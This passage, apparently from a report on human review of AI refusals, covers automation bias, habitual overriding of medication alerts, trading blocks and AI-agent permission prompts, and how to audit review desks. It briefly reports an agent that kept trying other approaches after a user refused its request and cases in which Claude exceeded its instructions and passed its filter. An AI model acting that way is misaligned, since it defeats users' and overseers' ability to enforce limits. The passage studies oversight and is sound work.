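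It is less obvious how much of the machine's reasoning to show. The hotline staff in Allegheny County saw a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that listing the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have led staff to think they needn't open the original records. A reason is most useful when the reviewer can check it quickly. "Takes warfarin, last dose 6 p.m.", with a link to the medication chart, is better than "unsafe combination". If the system can't give a reason, the screen should show that none is available.

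The reviewer also needs the evidence itself, including any that supports releasing the request. Hossain and colleagues' design marks missing evidence as missing, so that reviewers don't take a gap to mean there is no problem. Presenting evidence clearly isn't enough to make reviewers accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. A hospital should test a new review screen on cases with known answers, because its reviewers may like the screen even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

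The review screen should show the harm that waiting would cause, because the formula for overriding depends on it. Hossain and colleagues' fuller screens showed more about possible violations but nothing about the harm of a wrongful rejection, and the share of legitimate requests that people rejected rose from 8.3 to 14.2 percent. Adding the deadline, the likely harm from missing it and the available fallback might counteract this rise. This is an inference from the formula, and these experiments did not test it.

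Reviewers could also make their own judgement before seeing the machine's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for a decision before showing the advice. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. Recording this first judgement makes it possible to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, describes doing this by counting the cases in which someone abandons a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong output.

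At a refusal desk, this works only partly, because reviewers know that the system refused every request they see. A deployer can still hide the risk score and explanation until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision, or mix in some requests that the system allowed. In the 2 a.m. prescription example, the pharmacist could check the patient's kidney function and clotting test and record a provisional decision before opening the assistant's explanation. A recorded life-threatening allergy should appear at once, because the pharmacist needs to know about it however they reach a decision.

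## When overriding becomes routine

Few people will keep checking the evidence in every case if nearly every refusal turns out to be a mistake. A deployer creates an override for exceptional cases, but staff find they need it every day and eventually use it without checking the request. The system still refuses requests, but its refusals protect no one, because staff approve dangerous requests as quickly as harmless ones.

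The evidence from hospitals and trading firms doesn't involve AI, so it applies only by analogy. The evidence on AI agents is a closer analogy. People are approving actions the AI has proposed rather than overriding its refusals, but the action is still blocked until someone answers. In nearly all of these cases, the person who overrides also wants the action to go ahead. A separate reviewer has less to gain from a quick release and might take longer to start overriding out of habit.

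### How the habit forms

Routine overriding starts with wrongful refusals. Suppose a system shows an employee 40 refusals a day, of which one in 100 is correct. An employee who overrides them all will be right 99 percent of the time. Reading a refusal properly takes 30 seconds, while overriding it takes one click. Suppose also that only one wrongful release in 20 causes harm that the employee hears about. Over 2,000 refusals, or about 50 working days, the employee wrongly releases 20 requests but hears about harm from only one. Avoiding that one piece of bad news would have taken nearly 17 hours of reading, so overriding every refusal looks sensible to the employee.

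This process does not correct itself. The harm from an override may appear weeks later in another department, where nobody connects it with the override. Overriding is also so easy that staff have little reason to complain about the filter, so its owner may not know it needs fixing.

Repetition seems to matter more than the passage of time. In a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, 112 primary care clinicians received automatic reminders about their patients. The chance that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder in the same appointment, and fell further as more of the reminders were repeats. But clinicians' response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over the following months. If the same holds for AI refusals, a deployer can prevent much of the habitual overriding by reducing the number of refusals, especially repeated ones.

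### Medication alerts

Hospitals have the longest record of routine overrides. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts, depending on the study.

Later researchers also asked whether the overrides were appropriate. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues reported on about two million outpatient prescriptions at a large American academic health centre. The software issued 157,483 alerts, and clinicians overrode 52.6 percent of them. The researchers examined a sample of these overrides and judged 53 percent appropriate. Together, the two percentages suggest that clinicians wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts. In a 2018 study of inpatients, Nanji's group found that clinicians overrode 73.3 percent of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and that about 60 percent of these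 overrides were appropriate.

Adrian Wong and colleagues tracked patient outcomes after 2,448 overrides in intensive care. They judged 81.6 percent appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

### Emergency access to patient records

Hospital record systems usually limit which records each employee can open, but they let clinicians bypass the limit when necessary. In her doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, the Norwegian computer scientist Lillian Røstad explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules, and that in a crisis a doctor's need for information comes before privacy.

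Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on such exceptions. They concluded that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. In one month, staff used an exception to open the records of about 54 percent of some 99,000 patients, and about 43 percent of some 12,000 users did so at least once.

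Exceptions were probably this common because the ordinary rules didn't match how the hospital worked, for example when a patient moved between departments. The figures don't show that staff were snooping, but a snooper would have been very hard to find among so many exceptions. Users had to give a reason, but many chose a standard one or wrote something uninformative, and the log was too large for anyone to audit for misuse.

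In 2019, the Dutch data protection authority fined the Haga Hospital in The Hague after dozens of staff looked at a well-known patient's record without needing to. It criticised the hospital for checking too rarely who had opened which records.

### Citigroup's mistaken trade

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for dollars. This created orders worth $444 billion across 349 stocks. The trader checked one figure on the screen, but it also showed 58 million because a price feed had failed and the software had used −1 as the price.

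The software then displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were *soft blocks*, which the trader could override. The rest were *hard blocks*, the equivalent of locked refusals. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. The warning about the total value was at the bottom and gave no figure because the price data was missing.

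The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second window then showed that the remaining orders came to about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The hidden warnings therefore can't fully explain the mistake.

Later automatic controls suspended most of the remaining orders. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest, about 15 minutes after placing the order. Several European share indices fell for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The two UK regulators fined it almost £62 million in total.

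The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) suggests that overriding warnings was already a habit. In November 2020, another trader on the same desk had closed one of these warnings and sent an order with the wrong price limits. That trader said the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Two internal reviews that year found that managers in the firm's share-trading business did not monitor overrides of soft blocks. The evidence is circumstantial, because neither regulator established what the trader in the 2022 incident was thinking.

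Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013. The same block in London would have stopped the whole trade.

### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents that write and run code also ask for permission many times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming tool approve 97 percent of requests to take individual actions. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Most of these actions are harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they do examine some of what it proposes.

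To measure what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the tool. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it, while Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

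Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, described earlier, assumes that the reviewer starts out catching every dangerous action. These results suggest that this assumption is far too optimistic for routine permission requests. The apparent decline during a session is uncertain because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through quickly from the start. The testers also had no work of their own at risk. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make the filter the default.

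Many users turn off the tool's permission prompts. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 5 percent of active users of the command-line version allowed every shell command without a prompt, and another 43 percent had rules that were almost as broad. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed any command beginning with "python". Such a command can run almost any program, so the rule permits nearly everything.

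Users seem to let AI tools act without approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users who have had about 750 sessions. Some of that increase may be justified trust in a tool they know well.

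Other researchers have looked at why people stop reading permission requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 people before an experiment. Three said they read the requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that users' review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved everything in advance, often to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the user's files.

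Refusing an agent's request can also take more work than approving it. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. The practitioner could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the limit. Someone in that position learns that the questions continue until they approve.

### Careless people or a bad filter

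A high override rate (the share of refusals that people override) can mean that people are careless or that the filter is bad. The table shows two invented desks with 1,000 refusals each.

| | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 960 | 600 |
| Correct refusals | 40 | 400 |
| Wrongful refusals that staff override | 898 | 540 |
| Correct refusals that staff override | 2 | 360 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
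| Share of overrides that are wrongful releases | 0.2% | 40% |

Desk A has excellent staff and a terrible filter. Desk B has a better filter, but its staff override nine refusals in ten whether or not they are correct. To tell the desks apart, a manager can pick 100 overrides at random from each desk and ask a qualified person who had no part in them to judge each one on the information available at the time. That person would probably find no wrongful releases at Desk A and about 40 at Desk B. Sampling upheld refusals wouldn't help, because about 60 percent are wrongful at both desks.

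In Nanji's outpatient study, clinicians overrode 77.4 percent of allergy alerts and 78.0 percent of alerts about patients' kidney function. The researchers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 percent of the kidney ones. So the hospital should fix its allergy alerts, many of which probably came from old or vague entries in patients' records, but keep the kidney alerts and find out why clinicians dismiss them. The overall figure, 53 percent of overrides judged appropriate, doesn't show either problem, so a deployer should sample each category of refusal separately.

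The result depends on who judges the sample. A pharmacist may call an override inappropriate when the doctor had a good reason but didn't write it down. The manager can settle such cases by asking the doctor within a few days.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Fewer and better refusals

Reducing wrongful refusals deals with the cause of the habit, but it usually means missing more dangerous requests. In Anthropic's filter for Claude Code, a quick first check blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and a slower second check of the blocked actions reduces this to 0.4 percent. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, adding the second check raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. These error rates are direct evidence about an AI filter's refusals, though 52 cases is a small sample.

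Suppose the filter screens 10,000 harmless actions and 50 dangerous ones, and a person reviews every block. With the first check alone, the person would review about 897 blocks, and one in 19 would be correct. With both checks, the person would review about 82, and half would be correct. The second check lets about five more dangerous actions past the filter. But if reviewers of the longer list caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous actions on it, as Anthropic's testers did, reviewers of the shorter list would need to catch only a little over 15 percent to stop as many. They probably would, because they would have about a tenth as many cases to read and half of those would be dangerous.

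Restricting what an agent can access also reduces how often it asks for permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure of 84 percent fewer permission requests when Claude Code runs inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer where mistakes do little damage. Setting up a sandbox correctly takes work, and a badly configured one gives false reassurance.

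A deployer can also make a few refusals impossible to override if they are almost never wrong. After the mistaken trade, Citigroup added a hard block in London on any set of orders worth more than $4 billion. This limit is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so it should rarely stop a genuine order. Removing the override is dangerous where genuine exceptions exist, as in the trial where a hard stop delayed patients' treatment.

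#### Written reasons and second approvers

Asking for a written reason slows overriding, which is partly intended. At 20 seconds each, giving reasons for Desk A's 900 overrides would take its staff five hours. Staff who already override by habit will type "needed" or pick the first item on a menu, as many users of the Norwegian records system effectively did. The informative reasons there were still valuable, because Røstad and Edsberg could use them to identify which ordinary access rules needed changing. A reason is therefore worth asking for if somebody will read it and can change the filter.

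A second approver would catch more of Desk B's wrongful releases, but would take the extra staff time described earlier. A second approver who also sees a long series of wrongful refusals will form the same habit, so two-person approval works best where overrides are rare.

The request itself could also be more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could undo the action, with a stronger warning or an extra confirmation when they couldn't. This would direct people's attention to the few requests that most deserve it, as long as the system doesn't label too many actions irreversible.

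#### Expiry

Permission with no expiry date can stay in force after the reason for it has passed. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price had moved by 5 percent since the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the limit to 15 percent because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the trade in May 2022, when the firm put it back to 5 percent. A three-month expiry date, like the time limit on an interlock bypass, would have forced someone to reconsider the 15 percent limit.

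For AI agents, "always allow" could last until the end of a task or session. The questions would then return, and if they return too often, people will look for a way to switch them off altogether. A narrower permission can last longer. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a design that offered permissions with a limited scope, such as one folder, and users granted these 3.5 times as often as with the standard design.

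#### Named responsibility

Each override should record who made it, and each rule should have a named owner who must explain a high override rate. Without an owner, a rule can change informally. On another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on the size of quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, and didn't know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but nobody was able to check them.

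Attaching names to decisions can make people too cautious, as personal liability can, if managers investigate only overrides. An easy override also attracts impostors, so a deployer must verify the requester's identity outside the conversation with the AI.

#### Review afterwards

Checking overrides afterwards suits emergencies because it causes no delay. *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, advises healthcare providers to tell staff about access log checks and the consequences of reading records without authorisation. Staff who know about the checks have a reason to think before overriding a refusal.

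A trial at a large American medical centre suggests that prompt feedback reduces repeat violations. In 2022, John Jiang, Nick Culbertson and Ge Bai reported on 444 employees who had opened patients' records without authorisation. Of the 219 who received a warning by email, four did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 who received none. Culbertson ran a company that sells software for monitoring record access, so an independent repeat would be useful. The employees in the trial had clearly broken a rule, but a wrongful release at a refusal desk may be an honest error of judgement. In that case, the email should explain the mistake instead of threatening a penalty.

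Reviewing overrides afterwards can't undo a lethal dose, so it can't replace locking the most dangerous requests. If each check takes 10 minutes, Desk A would also need 150 hours to review all 900 of its overrides, and would find two wrongful releases. It should spend that time on its filter first.

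## Measuring whether a review process works

The two desks in the previous section had the same override rate, although the staff at one were far more accurate. A deployer can tell which kind of desk it runs only if it records each refusal in enough detail for someone to judge it again later. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no instrument for measuring whether human review meaningfully changes an AI system's outputs. The methods below therefore rest mostly on statistics and reasoning, and the worked examples are invented. The published audits concern social media disputes in the European Union, so they apply to AI refusals only by analogy.

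### What to record

| Part of the record | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The exact text or command, with its context | Lets a second person judge the same case |
| Reason given | The system's explanation, or a note that it gave none | Groups refusals by cause |
| Times | Refusal, notice, start of review, decision and action | Locates the delay |
| Reviewer | Name, role and time into the shift | Reveals fatigue and differences between people |
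| Decision | Upheld, overridden, partly released or timed out | Separates judgements from defaults |
| Grounds | The evidence checked and why it was decisive | Separates missing facts from disputed judgements |
| Outcome | What happened afterwards, and when somebody checked | Helps to find wrongful releases |

The record should also include the version of the model and filter, because a mid-month update can otherwise look like a change in the reviewers. Chaturvedi and colleagues add the system's settings, the documents it retrieved and its estimate of its own uncertainty, though no standard format exists for such records. They also point out that the records are sensitive. A hospital's refusal log contains patients' details, and a criminal could learn from a bank's log what its filter misses. The deployer can restrict access to the full text and delete it after a set period, while keeping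 the times, decisions and grounds.

### Which measures to report

Managers should measure time to decision from the refusal, not from when a reviewer opens the case, and should include cases that are still open. Suppose a review team with a 30-minute target receives 100 refusals, decides 90 of them on time and never answers the other ten. If managers count only decided cases, they will report that every decision met the target.

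A request is abandoned when the requester gives up before anyone decides. Some people give up because the fallback worked, and others because the patient has already gone without the drug, so someone should phone a sample of them to ask why. The log should also link repeated attempts. If a doctor rewords a question four times and the fifth version gets through, a log without links would show four unchallenged refusals and one ordinary request.

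Error rates depend on the denominator. Desk B in the previous section wrongly released 360 requests, which was 40 percent of its overrides but 90 percent of the correct refusals it reviewed. A deployer should report both rates, because readers need the first to judge how far to trust an override and the second to judge how much protection the refusals still provide.

Agreement between reviewers needs a correction for chance. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 refusals, each upholds 90, and they agree on 84. That sounds high, but two people who each upheld 90 percent at random would agree on about 82. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

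kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.11, so the reviewers agree barely more often than they would by chance. A high kappa would show that the reviewers apply the same standard, though that standard could still be wrong.

### Why the overturn rate misleads

Suppose a system refuses 10,000 requests in a month. Requesters contest 400 of the refusals and reviewers overturn 240, so the overturn rate is 60 percent. A manager can't conclude from this rate that most of the system's refusals are wrong, because nobody has looked at the other 9,600.

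A qualified person then examines a random sample of 300 uncontested refusals and finds that 15 of them, or 5 percent, were wrong. Because samples vary by chance, the 95 percent interval for the true share of wrong refusals runs from about 3 to 8 percent.

| | Refusals | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Contested | 400 | 240 |
| Uncontested | 9,600 | About 480 (290 to 780) |
| All | 10,000 | About 720 (530 to 1,020) |

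So about 7 percent of all refusals were wrong, and the desk corrected only a third of those. This assumes that the reviewers judged every contested case correctly. Insurers' overturn rates have the same weakness.

The overturn rate can fall when the process improves. Suppose the deployer adds an appeal button without changing the filter. Requesters now contest 1,200 refusals, and reviewers overturn 420. The overturn rate drops to 35 percent, but the share of wrongful refusals that reviewers correct rises to 58 percent.

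At 10 minutes a case, reviewing the sample of 300 takes 50 hours. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many cases, so a small deployer may prefer to combine several months of data. It can also sample dangerous categories more heavily, provided it weights the results by category size. Suppose 600 of the uncontested refusals were urgent and 9,000 were routine, and the auditor examined 150 of each. If 18 urgent and six routine refusals were wrong, the estimate is 12 percent of 600 plus 4 percent of 9,000, or 432 wrongful refusals. Without weighting, the 8 percent error rate across all 300 cases would give an estimate of 768.

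### What the EU's content disputes show

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with online platforms to certified outside bodies, whose decisions don't bind the platforms. Users can contest the removal of a post, the suspension of an account or a platform's decision to leave reported content online. Removals and suspensions resemble AI refusals more closely than decisions to leave content online do.

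Platforms handle most appeals against their moderation decisions internally. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites European Commission figures, dated 17 February 2026, showing that users had appealed 165 million decisions internally and platforms had reversed 30 percent of them. In the first half of 2025, outside appeal bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Both percentages cover only contested decisions, so neither gives the share of all moderation decisions that were wrong.

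#### Two rates that moved in opposite directions

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, asks the platform for the content in dispute. If the platform doesn't supply it within 30 days, the centre may rule in the user's favour by default. The table combines Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) with later figures from The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*. The last row is calculated from the others.

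| | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after seeing the content | 2,907 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Share of these that overturned the platform | 59% | 74% |
| Procedural decisions for the user | 7,378 | About 10,000 |
| Procedural decisions for the platform | None listed | About 1,950 |
| Share of all decisions that favoured the user | 88% | About 81% |

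At Appeals Centre Europe, the overturn rate rose among cases where the centre saw the content, but the share of all decisions that went in the user's favour fell. A default decision shows that the platform didn't cooperate, not that its original decision was wrong. Published headlines have mixed defaults with findings of error. The headline of the centre's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covered just over 1,500 decisions, was that the centre had overturned more than three quarters of them. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society explained that incorrect decisions by platforms were only one reason for the overturns. The newer figure of 74 percent looks similar but excludes defaults.

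#### What could explain the rise

The rise in the overturn rate from 59 to 74 percent doesn't necessarily mean that platforms made more mistakes, because the mix of cases also changed. Fraud reports, which have a high overturn rate, rose from 45 to 1,098 of the reviewed cases, according to a Turkish news article, *ACE, ilk şikayette kaldırılmayan içeriklerin yüzde 74'ünü itirazla kaldırttı*. Without them, the rate still rose from about 59 to 71 percent. For hate speech that platforms had left online, it rose from 70 to 82 percent.

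Users may have brought stronger cases, or the centre's reviewers may have become stricter. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) mentions that its review team more than doubled in recent months, and new reviewers may apply the rules differently. Having new and longer-serving reviewers judge the same cases would test whether they do.

The mix of complainants matters too. In the earlier period, three campaign groups that look for hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the 2,907 disputes in which the centre saw the content. It overturned the platforms' decisions in 68 percent of those. The centre could examine fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible account suspensions, and it overturned only about 35 percent of the ones it examined.

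Comparisons between platforms are no more reliable. The centre overturned 93 percent of YouTube's decisions and 67 percent of Facebook's, but Google, which owns YouTube, supplied only two of the more than 850 items the centre requested. YouTube's figure must therefore come almost entirely from content that was still public, so it is poor evidence about the platform's removals.

#### Fees and results

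The cost of an appeal also affects who makes one. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, note that all eleven outside bodies are free to users, while platforms pay whether they win or lose. They argue that this encourages quantity over quality. In a laboratory experiment that informed the law, an appeal process made platforms' decisions more accurate, but complainants had to pay a fee, refunded only if they won, and the rulings were binding. Sullivan and colleagues write from an industry working group whose members pay the outside bodies' fees, but charging users would probably deter weak appeals and so raise the overturn rate, even if the platforms' decisions stayed the same.

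Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee a remedy. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a German dispute settlement body where two of them work. User Rights rejected the platform's decision in 84.4 percent of all cases concluded in 2025, but in 72.1 percent of those with a substantive legal review. TikTok's handling of the content matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90 percent of cases, and that of Meta's platforms in about 13 percent. A hospital should likewise record whether the patient received the drug after an override, not just that the pharmacist released it.

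The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, identifies five problem areas, including the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions. None of these figures comes from a random sample of uncontested decisions, so they can't fill in the missing row in the worked example above.

### Why wrongful releases are harder to count

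Someone usually knows about a wrongful refusal, even if they don't complain. After a wrongful release, the requester may be satisfied, and the person harmed may not know that a review took place. The harm may also come months later, for example when a criminal uses a leaked record to open an account.

Suppose the desk follows up its 240 overrides and finds no harm. It could get that result by chance even if about 1.2 percent of its overrides did harm. So a month with no detected harm can't establish that the rate is below 1 percent, the threshold in the first worked example. If investigators could trace only one harmful release in 20, as in the previous section, the true rate could be nearly 25 percent.

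When a reviewer upholds a refusal, no one sees what would have happened if the AI had complied. The bail and credit cases described earlier have the same problem. Comparing harm after overrides with harm after upheld refusals doesn't solve it, because reviewers chose to override refusals when the request looked safer.

A deployer could fill this gap as the South African lender did, by releasing a random selection of borderline requests. That would suit requests that could at worst cause a small, recoverable loss, but not requests involving drug orders or power lines.

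### Three partial answers

In a *blind second review*, another qualified person judges a case without knowing the first decision or what happened afterwards. A reasonable override would look careless to a reviewer who knew that the patient later had a bad reaction. The second reviewer should receive a mixture of overridden, upheld and uncontested refusals, and a third person can settle disagreements. This method finds mistakes that one competent person would make and another would not, but it misses those that everyone makes, such as trusting a forged letter that looks genuine.

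*Planted test cases* have known answers, so they can reveal mistakes that reviewers share. The deployer adds invented requests to the queue, some harmless and some dangerous, and counts how many the reviewers get wrong. Anthropic did something similar when it showed its testers a dangerous command in place of the real one. If reviewers release four of 50 dangerous test requests, their estimated error rate on dangerous requests is 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 19 percent.

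A planted request must have no real effect if a reviewer releases it, so it could involve a fictional patient, for example. Reviewers should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are. Too many test cases would make dangerous requests seem common and reviewers unusually alert, so the desk would look better than it is. The organiser should stop adding test cases when real cases are waiting.

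The third method is to follow up every override on a date that suits the type of harm. A hospital might check a patient's record for bleeding a week after releasing an antibiotic, while a bank might wait until most fraud victims would have reported a loss. Reviewing every override in full would take too long at a busy desk, but software can search for these events and send only the suspicious cases to a person. The record should distinguish "no harm found" from "nobody checked".

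### Feeding decisions back into the filter

Reviewing refusals one at a time doesn't stop the system from making the same mistake again. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use the outside bodies' decisions to clarify their rules, adjust the thresholds of automated systems and update moderators' training. For AI refusals, the review board could group confirmed wrongful refusals by cause each month and give each cause to a named owner. The patient record needs changing if a patient's weight was missing, or the filter if its threshold was badly chosen. If the filter belongs to the developer, the deployer can only send the cases to the developer.

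Before any change goes live, engineers should test the new filter on saved cases that include both correct and wrongful refusals. Otherwise they could remove 100 wrongful refusals without noticing that the filter now misses ten dangerous requests.

Training a filter directly on overrides is riskier, because the filter copies the reviewers' mistakes. At Desk B, a filter that learned to treat every overridden request as harmless would allow dangerous ones automatically. Upheld and uncontested refusals are unreliable examples too, since some are wrong. And if reviewers defer more often to confident senior doctors, the filter may learn to favour those doctors' writing style.

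Mistakes that enter the filter this way are hard to discover. Once the filter allows a type of request, those requests no longer reach the review desk, so refusals fall and the filter appears to have improved. The deployer can reduce this danger by training only on cases that a blind second reviewer has confirmed. It should also keep a separate set of independently judged test cases and regularly examine a random sample of the requests that the filter allows.

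Chaturvedi and colleagues propose setting limits in advance on measures such as the override rate, with automatic escalation when a measure crosses its limit. A sudden fall in the override rate deserves as much attention as a rise, because it could mean that the filter has improved, that reviewers are exhausted or that requesters have stopped appealing.

### Drills for surges and absent reviewers

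Ordinary records can't show how a review desk would cope with an emergency it hasn't had. Waymo's confirmation checks, for example, had worked in smaller outages before the San Francisco blackout. Chaturvedi and colleagues recommend matching the expected volume of reviews to reviewers' stated capacity. A drill can test whether reviewers actually have that capacity.

Organisers can run a surge drill by replaying saved refusals in a training copy of the system. The four-reviewer desk described earlier could practise with three times its usual number of refusals. The organisers should record whether the alarm sounds before the desk starts missing its target, when extra reviewers start work and how many urgent cases miss their deadlines. Some of the refusals should be duplicates, and many should share one cause, such as a lost data feed, to test whether anyone notices the shared cause and fixes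 it once.

An absent-reviewer drill can be much smaller. In the 2 a.m. prescription example, the hospital could enter an order for a fictional patient and arrange for the duty pharmacist not to answer, while a colleague covers real orders. The organisers then check whether the senior physician takes over and the alternative treatment is ready by the times set in the hospital's procedure. They should also run the drill with the senior physician unavailable.
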